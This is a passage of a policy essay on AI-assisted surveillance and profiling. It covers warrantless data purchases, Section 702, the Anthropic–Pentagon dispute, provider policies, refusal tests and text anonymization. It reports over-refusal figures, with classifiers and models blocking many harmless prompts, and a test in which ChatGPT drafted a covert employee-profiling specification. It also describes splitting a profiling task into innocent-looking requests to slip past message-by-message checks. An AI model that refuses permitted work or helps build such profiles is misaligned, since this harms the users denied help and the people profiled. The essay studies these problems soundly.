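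Laperruque and Ringrose would rather have Congress pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they would otherwise need legal process to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it. Supporters tried and failed to attach similar limits to the renewal of Section 702 in 2026. The bill mainly concerns data from communications and online services, so it may not cover a shop's own list of purchases. It would also leave agencies free to analyse whatever they could still obtain. Montana restricted similar data purchases by its own agencies in 2025, but a state cannot restrict the FBI's.

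### Public posts and the Privacy Act

Reading the resident's forum posts is not a search, and no federal statute requires a warrant to run a model over them. The most relevant statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, governs the records federal agencies keep about people. In principle it suits the problem well, because it requires agencies to keep only information relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose and restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which would include most political posts.

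The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover foreign students. Its restriction on recording speech does not apply to authorised law enforcement activity, and police and intelligence agencies can exempt their files from many of its other duties. The Act usually does not cover a data broker's own database, even if an agency searches it every day, unless the broker runs it on the agency's behalf.

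The Act also reflects an older way of using files, in which an official already knew whose file to open. Most of its duties apply to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. An analyst who searches for the resident's username is retrieving information this way, but one who asks a model which people on the forum seem ill is not. If the model answers with the resident's username and the analyst files the answer under it, the Act may then cover that record, but the agency has already drawn the inference.

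Agencies can also pass records to one another under exceptions to the Act, including one for "routine uses" that they define themselves in published notices. Other statutes give some kinds of data, such as tax records, stronger protection. In April 2025, the Treasury agreed that ICE could request taxpayers' addresses from the Internal Revenue Service, which had collected them to administer taxes. Judges have disagreed about whether tax law allows this.

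### Section 702 in December 2026

The largest dispute about data the government already holds is over Section 702, the law at issue in *Hasbajrami*, which covers the collection of foreigners' messages. Congress used short extensions to keep the law in force past an April deadline, but it lapsed on June 12, 2026.

Collection nevertheless continues. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4 by anoni.net, explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the program through one-year certifications. The court approved the latest set on March 17. The law allows collection to continue until those certifications expire, probably in March 2027, and companies still have to comply.

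In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. The government's allies want to put an extension in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, they hope to do this before a new Democratic majority takes over, since it would probably reform the program. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are among those pushing for renewal, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include the extension in the defence bill.

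Lawmakers also disagree about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about an American. A House amendment that would have required one failed on a 212–212 tie in April 2024. Congress instead required FBI staff to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for most such searches and to record their reasons. The New York ruling in *Hasbajrami* went further than Congress had, but it does not bind other courts.

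All of these proposals concern searches for a particular American, but a language model may reveal private information about Americans without such a search. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign target has discussed this year, the summary could include the fact that the target's cousin in Ohio is being treated for cancer, though nobody searched for the cousin. Rules about search terms associated with Americans might never apply. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues more generally that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans. A warrant requirement would protect the cousin only if Congress defined a search by what it reveals about Americans as well as by what the analyst types.

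### What agencies are known to do

The best evidence of how agencies use purchased data is a September 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which Resch describes. In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, CBP had six contracts for access to two phone-location databases, and its logs recorded more than 55,000 queries. ICE had nine contracts, and the logs from one provider recorded more than 16,000 queries. CBP, ICE and the Secret Service broke the department's privacy rules by buying and using such data without the required assessments.

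ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using the data. In the autumn of 2025 it signed a $2.3 million contract with PenLink. The contract includes Webloc, which tracks phones over time, and Tangles, which PenLink describes as AI-powered software for searching social media and other websites. An agency with both can compare what people post with where their phones go. The contract does not establish how ICE officers have used the tools.

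The FBI also buys information on Americans and intends to continue, as its director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress (Schneier and Cohn, *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, 2026). It has bought 5,000 licences for Babel X, a tool for searching social media and other public sources.

Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists a Palantir service that uses language models to summarise and translate tips sent to ICE. Anthropic has said that defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things. Neither disclosure shows an agency using a model to build profiles of Americans from bought records.

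The clearest reported case of inference from movements involves the US Border Patrol, though it does not appear to involve a language model. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras across the country, and an algorithm that flags suspicious routes, to pick out drivers for local police to stop. Its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, replied that it uses the cameras to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under its own policies and constitutional limits. If the report is right, the Border Patrol is already acting on conclusions drawn from many sightings of a car, none of which would be suspicious alone.

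Journalists made other claims, with less evidence, in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), a live podcast with the technology outlet 404 Media. They said that ICE uses Palantir's software to track and round up immigrants, and that the military used Claude in bombing Iran. Jason Koebler of 404 Media called the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". Purchases do make that possible, but his remark does not prove that officials intend it.

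Some of the most vivid accounts are openly hypothetical. In *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance*, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) imagine a woman driving to a protest in Chicago, where a licence-plate camera reads the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and alerts federal agents. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) describes officials matching protesters' anonymous accounts to bought data while AI personas infiltrate their group chats. Ball calls this a near-future hypothetical but says all the necessary technology is already in use. The experiments on identifying people from their posts make the matching believable.

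Public evidence shows that agencies have capable models and bulk data on Americans, but not yet that any agency routinely runs those models on the data.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

This possibility led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted most military and intelligence uses of Claude, including foreign intelligence, but insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

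Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the first exception in a statement on February 26. He noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, could assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. To the extent that such surveillance was legal, he thought this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. Amodei did not name the mosaic theory, but he was applying it to the analysis of data as well as its collection.

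The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Both men could be right about the law, because they seem to have meant different things by surveillance. Tapping everyone's phone without a warrant is illegal. Buying everyone's location history and asking a model to summarise it may be legal, since the argument about *Chatrie* is unresolved. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would permit it as long as it remained lawful. If the Pentagon did not want to do this, the exception would have made little practical difference, but officials still had a reason to resist it, because a supplier's idea of "mass surveillance" may be vague and an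 officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a company will object.

After negotiations failed, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, labelled the company a supply chain risk, and told military contractors not to do business with it.

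OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Under the terms it later published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but may not "intentionally" use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. After critics said an earlier version could allow the use of purchased data, OpenAI added wording saying the ban covers deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans with personal information the government has bought. It also said the National Security Agency and other defence intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

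On paper, OpenAI obtained a limit on purchased data that Congress has not enacted. But words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow the use of Americans' records that turn up in a search for someone else. The contract covers only one supplier and one department, and the two can amend it without outside approval. Faiza Patel's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), published months after the deal, still warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful tool it could use against Americans.

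Anthropic sued in March. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable basis to think it would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). At the end of August, observers expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was pending before the federal appeals court in Washington.

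Lin decided that the government may not punish a supplier for publicly refusing to help it analyse bought data with AI, but she did not decide whether the government may do such analysis.

### The case for use and the case against

Officials have good reasons to want these tools. Location data can lead police to a suspect when they have none, as it did with Chatrie, and a model can find the one relevant tip among thousands. In December 2025, police used Flock's licence-plate cameras to trace the car of the man suspected of killing two students at Brown University and an MIT professor. Delay in such a case could lead to more deaths. Supporters point out that the data is lawfully for sale, and that it would be strange if advertisers and foreign intelligence services could study Americans' movements while the FBI could not.

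Barring government agencies from buying the data does not make it private, because others can still buy it. But an agency that wrongly decides someone is a drug dealer can arrest or deport them, while an advertiser that makes the same mistake can only show them the wrong advertisement. The better response to foreign buyers is to restrict the sale of the data.

It is harder to say how often the tools work. Schneier and Cohn complain that the government has never provided a full analysis of what mass surveillance costs and achieves. They say Flock counts a match in its database as a solved crime. A well-known success like the one at Brown shows that the cameras can help, but not how often they do or how many innocent drivers police investigate.

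Ball writes that after Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's mass collection in 2013, the agency could point to only one result, an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball's explanation is that the agency was collecting more than it could analyse, a limit that language models remove. If Ball is right, the past failures that critics often cite as a reason to stop are weak evidence of how useful or harmful the same data could be now.

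Mistakes are the most immediate danger, because screening a large population for something rare flags mostly innocent people. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* describes the case of Jorge Molina, a warehouse worker in Arizona. Google's records accurately placed Molina's account near a murder, but police wrongly concluded that he was holding the phone. The likelier suspect was his mother's former boyfriend, who had been using an old phone still logged in to Molina's account. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job and his car.

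The other danger is accurate inference about people who have done nothing wrong. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Venntel and its parent describes a Catholic priest who resigned after a group bought location data and used it to expose him. The buyer was private, and no official had to break a law to expose him. An administration that wanted to embarrass its critics could buy similar data.

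Homeland Security's record weakens supporters' argument that agencies already have inspectors, privacy officers and courts to prevent abuse. The department's acting privacy officer temporarily halted projects using Venntel's data because of unanswered legal questions, but parts of the department kept pursuing such tools. One CBP employee used location data to track coworkers, and the inspector general thought the agency's oversight was unlikely to have caught it. The inspector general eventually found these problems, but years after the purchases.

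### Comparing the controls

Requiring a warrant for each query is the strictest control. It suits an investigation of one person, because a judge can ask why police suspect them and limit the dates and sources. It works poorly for questions about a whole population. Laperruque and Ringrose set out standards that courts could apply to geofence warrants after *Chatrie*. Judges could demand probable cause that everyone in the area committed the crime, which would rule out almost every such search. Or they could follow Kavanaugh's suggestion at oral argument and demand probable cause that everyone there would provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. A request to find everyone in a city who seems ill would fail both tests. Requiring a warrant would therefore effectively ban screening the public, which seems right for most questions.

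Purpose limits are more flexible. An agency that bought location data to find smugglers could not use it to see who attended a protest. This addresses the main risk with stored data, that officials collect it for one reason and later use it for another. Germany's constitutional court built much of its test on this idea. But agencies write their purposes broadly. Almost anything CBP does with a car's movements could count as border security, so the limit has to name the offence or threat.

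Logging queries costs little and interferes least with urgent work, but logs can't prevent misuse unless someone reads them. Homeland Security had logs, but some users shared accounts, which makes it hard to tell who ran a search. With language models, the number of queries is also a poor measure of how many people a model assessed. CBP's 55,000 queries could have concerned fewer people than one prompt about everyone in a city. A useful log would record the prompt, the databases the model could reach, the number of people it considered and what the official did with the answer.

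Testing before purchase could prevent more of the errors. Since April 2025, the White House budget office has required agencies to test high-impact AI systems and assess their effects before using them, though it exempts national security systems and allows waivers. A good test would measure the aggregation gain on people like those the agency plans to screen. If combining datasets adds nothing, the agency has no reason to buy the additional data. A research office at Homeland Security apparently bought access to Venntel before anyone had approved a required assessment, which suggests that the requirement alone is not enough. Congress could withhold the money until someone outside the purchasing office approves the assessment.

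Contract terms are the quickest to adopt, and the OpenAI deal shows that they can cover things the law does not. They are also the easiest to escape, because a supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, and an agency that dislikes the terms can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did within hours. Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing, but other companies can still agree.

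The right safeguards depend on how the agency got the data. Congress should require a warrant for phone-location records whether the agency buys them or demands them, since the user's interest is the same. For public posts, it is more realistic to require written approval for questions that cover many people and for identifying the people behind pseudonyms. For stored data, the approver should also explain in writing why the new question fits the reason the agency was allowed to collect the data. The approver should be outside the investigating office and should see the exact question, because an investigator using a model with access to all three kinds of data can turn a search for one smuggler into a list of everyone with similar driving patterns just by rewording the prompt.

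## When a model should decline to piece facts together

Warrants, purpose limits and outside approvers restrain officials, but not a landlord or former partner who pastes the resident's posts into a chatbot. The only obstacle then may be the model's training or the rules of the company that runs it. A model can easily decline an outright request for a stranger's medical history, but people can also build a profile from questions that do not seem to be about anyone in particular.

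Suppose someone asks a model which districts a certain tram line serves, the next week which treatments follow a three-week cycle, and later which greyhound rescue groups in the city publish photographs of new owners. A commuter, a worried relative and a dog lover might each ask one of these questions, and a model that refused them would be useless. But someone who asks all three may be looking for the resident. Judging each message separately therefore has the same weakness as judging each car trip separately in *Maynard*.

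*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media. A request to fix a bug reveals little about what a program is for, and the operators' requests to translate protest announcements would have looked ordinary too. But they reportedly also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the tool, which made its purpose plain to anyone who looked at all the requests together.

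### Messages, conversations, accounts and tasks

Checking each message on its own is the cheapest and most private option, because the provider can delete a message once the model has answered it. This catches blunt requests, such as one for a named woman's home address. It misses the questions about trams, treatments and greyhounds because it never checks them together. It also raises false alarms, because "Where does she live?" could come from a stalker or from someone asking about a character in a novel.

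Checking the whole conversation barely reduces the user's privacy, because the model has to read the earlier messages anyway to give sensible answers. If someone asks all three questions in one sitting, the model may notice that they point to one household, but by then it has already supplied most of the pieces. Deciding which question to refuse is like Kerr's problem of deciding on which day tracking becomes a search. The best one to refuse is the question that connects the pieces to a person, since the earlier answers can be found in any encyclopaedia or transport map.

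Checking a user's whole account can connect questions asked weeks apart, but it intrudes much more on the user's privacy. To notice that someone has asked about the same stranger five times in six months, the provider has to keep the messages, link them to the user and work out whom they concern. The resulting file could reveal a journalist's sources, or an illness that the user keeps reading about. The provider would have to compile such a file on every user to stop some of them from piecing together facts about other people. Chatbots that remember past conversations already hold much of this data, but users agreed to that for convenience, not so that the provider could search it for suspicious patterns.

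Account checks would also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone profiling a private person to harm them, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among 100 million accounts, it would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag about a million.

A flagged user may be reported to the police as well as refused. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The figure is not specific to profiling, and OpenAI did not say how many accounts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell what share it referred. OpenAI has tried to make monitoring less intrusive. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which is meant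 to detect misuse without exposing customers' conversations. The system would limit what employees see, but software would still have to analyse the messages, and a user who lost an account because of a wrong flag would be no better off.

Agents are easier to judge in one respect, because an agent usually needs to know the user's goal in order to plan, while someone asking separate questions can keep their purpose to themselves. A provider can therefore examine the goal, the searches and the draft answer together. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents, called dots, take an action. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 often identified a person while answering an ordinary business question, so a check has to cover what the agent finds as well as its goal. This takes extra time and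 computing, and may expose the user's connected email and files to another layer of analysis.

A model should probably judge each conversation as a whole by default, or the whole task when it can search the web or open files. A provider should look back through an account only when a conversation or task has given it a specific reason. This will miss some stalkers who spread their requests over several conversations, but catching them would require monitoring everyone.

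### Contextual integrity as a set of questions

Whatever the provider checks, the model needs a standard for deciding which answers do harm. Sorting facts into public and private does not work, because all the resident's remarks were public. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, holds that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Describing a flow means naming five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence.

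The resident told other forum users, under a pseudonym, about irritating trips to a hospital. If a landlord learns the resident's name and probable cancer diagnosis, the recipient, the type of information and the terms of sharing have all changed, even though the posts are still where the resident put them.

Inference fits awkwardly into Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, because when a model infers a diagnosis, nobody has sent it. The simplest fix is to treat the model as the sender, so that its answer is a new flow of information and needs its own justification. New practices may also lack settled norms. Forum users, for example, probably disagree about whether strangers may run their posts through a model. Even established norms can be bad, such as an office's habit of keeping quiet about a manager who harasses staff. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a new flow would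 serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one.

A model can turn the theory into questions about a request:

- Who is the subject? It may be the user, someone who has agreed, or someone who knows nothing about it. One text can also have several subjects, as when the hospital patient is the resident's child.
- Is that person private or public, and in what role? A mayor's votes are public business, but a mayor's chemotherapy usually is not.
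- Which trait does the user want? Someone's health, religion, immigration status or home address can do far more damage than their taste in films.
- Where did the data come from? People expect different things of a company register, a pseudonymous forum and a leaked file.
- Who will receive the answer, and what power do they have over the subject?

The request usually shows which trait the user wants, and often where the data came from. The model mostly depends on the user to say who the subject is and who will get the answer. A useful rule is to rely on the user's word only when the answer would do little harm if the user were lying.

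### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" other people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. They also ban classifying people by their behaviour or traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. Customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing or employment without human review.

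OpenAI's ban on aggregating private or sensitive information is a poor fit for a mosaic, because a fact such as owning a greyhound is neither private nor sensitive. Its ban on inferring sensitive attributes covers the resident's illness. OpenAI would have to rely on its general rule against compromising other people's privacy to protect the resident's name, even though the name is what makes the illness dangerous to reveal.

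Police, intelligence and national security customers need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's published principles for these partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance and protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreigners. They also rule out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. OpenAI says the principles apply to its existing work with the Pentagon.

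The principles are looser about inference than the ordinary rules, however. An ordinary customer may not classify people by inferring sensitive attributes, but under the principles, inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people is objectionable when a government then uses those traits to disadvantage them. An agency with legal authority could argue that it may work out who is ill as long as it does not act against them. OpenAI also accepts that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive work, so it might not learn what the agency did with the information.

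OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company's announcement of the October 29, 2026 version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the spec's five values is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as including attention to the people affected and to relevant social norms. This is close to contextual integrity, though OpenAI does not present it that way.

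Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new text with the old. The red lines are unchanged from OpenAI (2025) and still exclude mass surveillance and persecution. The explanation of the top-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override, now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information. OpenAI also added a note telling models not to get around restrictions by delegating, which matters when an agent splits a job among others that each see only a harmless fragment. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Requests to profile someone are often difficult. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

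The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent, scoring their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, and misusing private information such as health data. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. It also advises Claude to choose a response as if setting a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and notes that this helps when someone breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Since 2024 Anthropic has let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but not for domestic surveillance.

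### How models behave in tests

Hussain's October 2026 study tested ChatGPT on 110 requests for help with surveillance. Half were attempts to get around its safeguards. The other 55 were plain requests like those an ordinary user might make, and are a better guide to what the model declines by default. In spring 2026, the researchers ran each plain request in a fresh, logged-out session on the public website and coded every answer by hand.

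ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%. It helped with six of seven requests about physical surveillance, such as camera networks, but only two of seven about largely automated surveillance. It helped with 17 of the 26 requests in the three categories closest to profiling: targeting individuals, inferring private traits and writing surveillance code. Fewer than half of the replies to plain requests mentioned any legal or ethical concern, and fewer than half suggested a more private alternative.

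The researchers did not design the prompts as a representative sample, so the 60% figure does not measure how often ChatGPT helps people spy on each other. Some of the requests could be legitimate engineering questions. OpenAI does not disclose which model version its public site uses, so the test is hard to repeat. The study also provides little evidence about mosaics, because each session contained one request, and the examples it describes are requests for plans, methods or code instead of a profile of a real person.

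*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), published in November, comes closer to casework, with 32 investigation and surveillance tasks in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each abstained from 15 tasks and GPT-6 Sol from 13. All three abstained from seven of the 22 technical tasks, but from at least six of the seven real-time investigations. When they answered, they averaged between 0.80 and 0.93 out of 1.

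An abstention could be a refusal or a failure to find the answer, and each model had one attempt per task. If refusals explain most of the difference, the models are responding mainly to whether a request looks like an investigation, and much less to the analysis an investigation requires. A test of the mosaic problem would split the work of building a profile across several requests that each look innocent, and record when, if ever, the model detected the profile. It would also need innocent people asking the same questions, to measure how many of them the model refused.

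### Responses short of refusal

A model can reveal private information by the way it refuses a request. If it discusses the health of most people and declines only when it finds signs of illness, the refusal confirms the illness. The government made a similar point in *Halkin* when it would neither confirm nor deny whose messages it had acquired. A model should therefore decide whether to decline based on the kind of question, before it looks for the answer.

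A narrower answer often serves an honest user almost as well. The harm in the resident's case comes from connecting an illness to a name, so the model can withhold whichever of the two the user lacks. If the user has only a pseudonymous account, the model can summarize the posts without naming their author, which does less harm. A landlord already knows the name, so the model has to withhold the illness.

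Stating uncertainty helps if the recipient will check the answer before acting on it. For example, a doctor can order a test after learning that a symptom has a 60% chance of indicating some disease. But a landlord who is told that an applicant has a 60% chance of being seriously ill can choose someone else and never find out whether the applicant was ill, so an honest probability may do as much harm as a confident claim.

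### Six requests

The resident pastes in ten years of posts and asks what a stranger could learn from them. The model should help, because the subject has consented and the purpose is protection. It cannot be sure that the posts belong to the person asking, since a landlord could paste the same text and tell the same story. But the real writer already knows their own name and diagnosis, so the useful part of the answer is which posts reveal them. The model can say that the Tuesday complaints suggest a medical condition, and that the tram line, the language and the dog together narrow the search to a few households. It can suggest edits without naming the illness or searching the web for the family. An impostor would still learn something, but much less than from a full profile.

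Suppose a journalist asks whether a council member has voted on projects that benefit a relative. The model should combine voting records, company registers and declared interests as thoroughly as it can, because these records are kept so that the public can check on officials. It doesn't need to verify that the user is a journalist, since any voter may ask the same question. It should mark each link as documented or inferred, because a shared surname could wrongly implicate a stranger. The relative is a private person, so the answer should cover the financial interest and leave out anything else the records imply. The Lithuanian declarations that revealed officials' sexual orientation show that a check on conflicts of interest can easily expose more than it needs to.

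The hardest of the six cases is a user who asks who is behind an anonymous account that is threatening them. The user may be in danger and the harasser has a weak claim to anonymity, but a stalker looking for a woman who has cut off contact could tell the same story. Even a system with 90% precision gets one name in ten wrong, and a wrong name could lead the user to confront an innocent neighbour. The model should withhold the identity and help with everything else, such as keeping a dated record of the messages, reporting them to the platform and the police, and asking a court to make the platform disclose who owns the account. It can also check the user's own posts for details that might tell the harasser where the user lives. Police sometimes ignore such reports, so withholding the name can hurt a genuine victim. Still, the platform's records are usually better evidence than a guess from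 writing style, and a judge has ways to examine the user's story that a chatbot lacks.

The landlord has an applicant's name and forum username and asks whether the applicant would be a reliable tenant. The model should decline to read the posts for personal traits. The applicant's Portuguese suggests national origin, the child reveals family status, and the hospital visits suggest a disability. US federal law generally forbids landlords from discriminating on any of these grounds. The model can still help by drafting criteria to apply to every applicant, such as proof of income and a reference from a previous landlord, and by explaining how to run a lawful credit check.

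Suppose an employer asks which member of staff wrote an anonymous complaint about a manager, and supplies a folder of work emails for comparison. The model should decline to name or rank suspects, even if the employer holds every email lawfully and describes the task as an ordinary comparison of documents. Staff wrote the emails to do their jobs, and the answer would go to the people most able to punish the writer. The model should offer instead to help investigate what the complaint alleges. If someone had stolen customer records, the model could help the employer read the access logs for the affected files, because the question would be limited to a specific incident and the logs exist for that purpose. Models do not always make this distinction. In Hussain's study, ChatGPT answered a plain request for a covert employee profiling product with a specification that included estimating how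 likely each employee was to complain.

If an agency uses an ordinary OpenAI account to upload 400 names and ask which people have a dangerous condition that affects about 1% of the public, the model should decline, because law enforcement and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval. An approved agency should have to build the authorization, the exact question and the permitted data into the system, since a model cannot tell whether an officer who types "I have a warrant" is telling the truth. A narrow lookup, such as which of the 400 hold an expired pilot's licence, is easier to justify than using people's posts to guess who is ill.

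The agency also needs to know how many of the results may be wrong. With the error rates from the earlier base-rate example, the model would flag about 23 people, about 20 of whom would not have the condition. If the names came from a list of people at a protest, the model should refuse even a simple lookup that would help single them out.

Some will object that a company's model should not overrule an elected government. OpenAI accepts much of this argument, writing that decisions about intrusions on privacy belong to governments that are accountable and follow the law. The argument supports having the model refuse only in clear cases and send doubtful ones to a named official outside the investigation, but it is a weak reason to comply when nobody has supplied any authorization.

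### Over-refusal and open-weight models

Rules like these will also stop people with good reasons. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often recent models refuse harmless prompts. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of those in XSTest, an older collection, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one whose harmless prompts are meant to look harmful. The prompts are not specifically about privacy, but a frightened person asking about an anonymous account is likely to sound suspicious in much the same way.

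These refusals can also come from a classifier the provider runs to block requests before or during the reply, or from a filter that checks the finished text. On another collection of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Teaching the model to tell a victim from a stalker would not have prevented the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total. A provider that wants better judgment about profiling therefore also has to decide which requests should reach the model.

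Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what refusals can achieve. No provider monitors how people use a downloaded model, and the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only months. Wen and Li found that some can even name people from memory.

A determined stalker may still get the answer by installing their own model. A landlord who is only curious about an applicant probably won't go to that trouble, and much profiling may be just as casual, though I know of no study that has measured how much. Refusal is therefore most useful where it deters casual users and hardly hinders honest ones, as with the landlord, and least useful where honest users lose a lot, as with the resident's own posts.

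### Anonymizing text before sharing it

Writers can also protect themselves by changing what they post. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, compared several tools by having a strong model try to infer eight traits, such as age, location and occupation, from Reddit-style texts. They also scored how readable and faithful to the original each version was:

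| Version of the text | Traits inferred correctly | Usefulness (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | 61.4% | 0.63 |
| Identifiers masked by Microsoft's Azure service | 41.1% | 0.83 |
| Rewritten by RUPTA, a tool that balances privacy and usefulness | 41.7% | 0.84 |
| Rewritten using feedback from a model that tries to infer the traits | 36.5% | 0.79 |
| Rewritten by the researchers' own tool, IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.92 |

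Paraphrasing damaged the text most and hid almost nothing, because the clues remain when the wording changes. IntentAnony instead identifies the writer's purpose, lists the clues that together support each inference, and blurs or removes the ones the message doesn't need. This resembles contextual integrity, since it may keep a detail in one setting and remove it in another.

IntentAnony's effect varied widely by trait. It cut correct inferences about location from 59% to 10%, but those about gender only from 89% to 73%, and it did not reduce those about income. On a second collection, rewriting with a model's feedback lowered the overall rate of correct inferences to 33%, compared with 41% for IntentAnony, but with a larger loss of usefulness.

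A simpler option is Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and mask personally identifiable information. A writer could download it and clean a text without first sending it to a company. It is better suited to names and phone numbers than to details like a dog or a bad night on the tram, which can identify someone only when combined.

That is also the main weakness of IntentAnony, which rewrites one text at a time. A post asking for advice about a limping greyhound has to mention the greyhound, and a complaint about a late tram has to name the line. Each post would pass on its own, but a reader who found both could start narrowing down the household. A better tool would check a new post against everything the writer has already published, preferably on the writer's own computer so that nobody else has to hold the collection.
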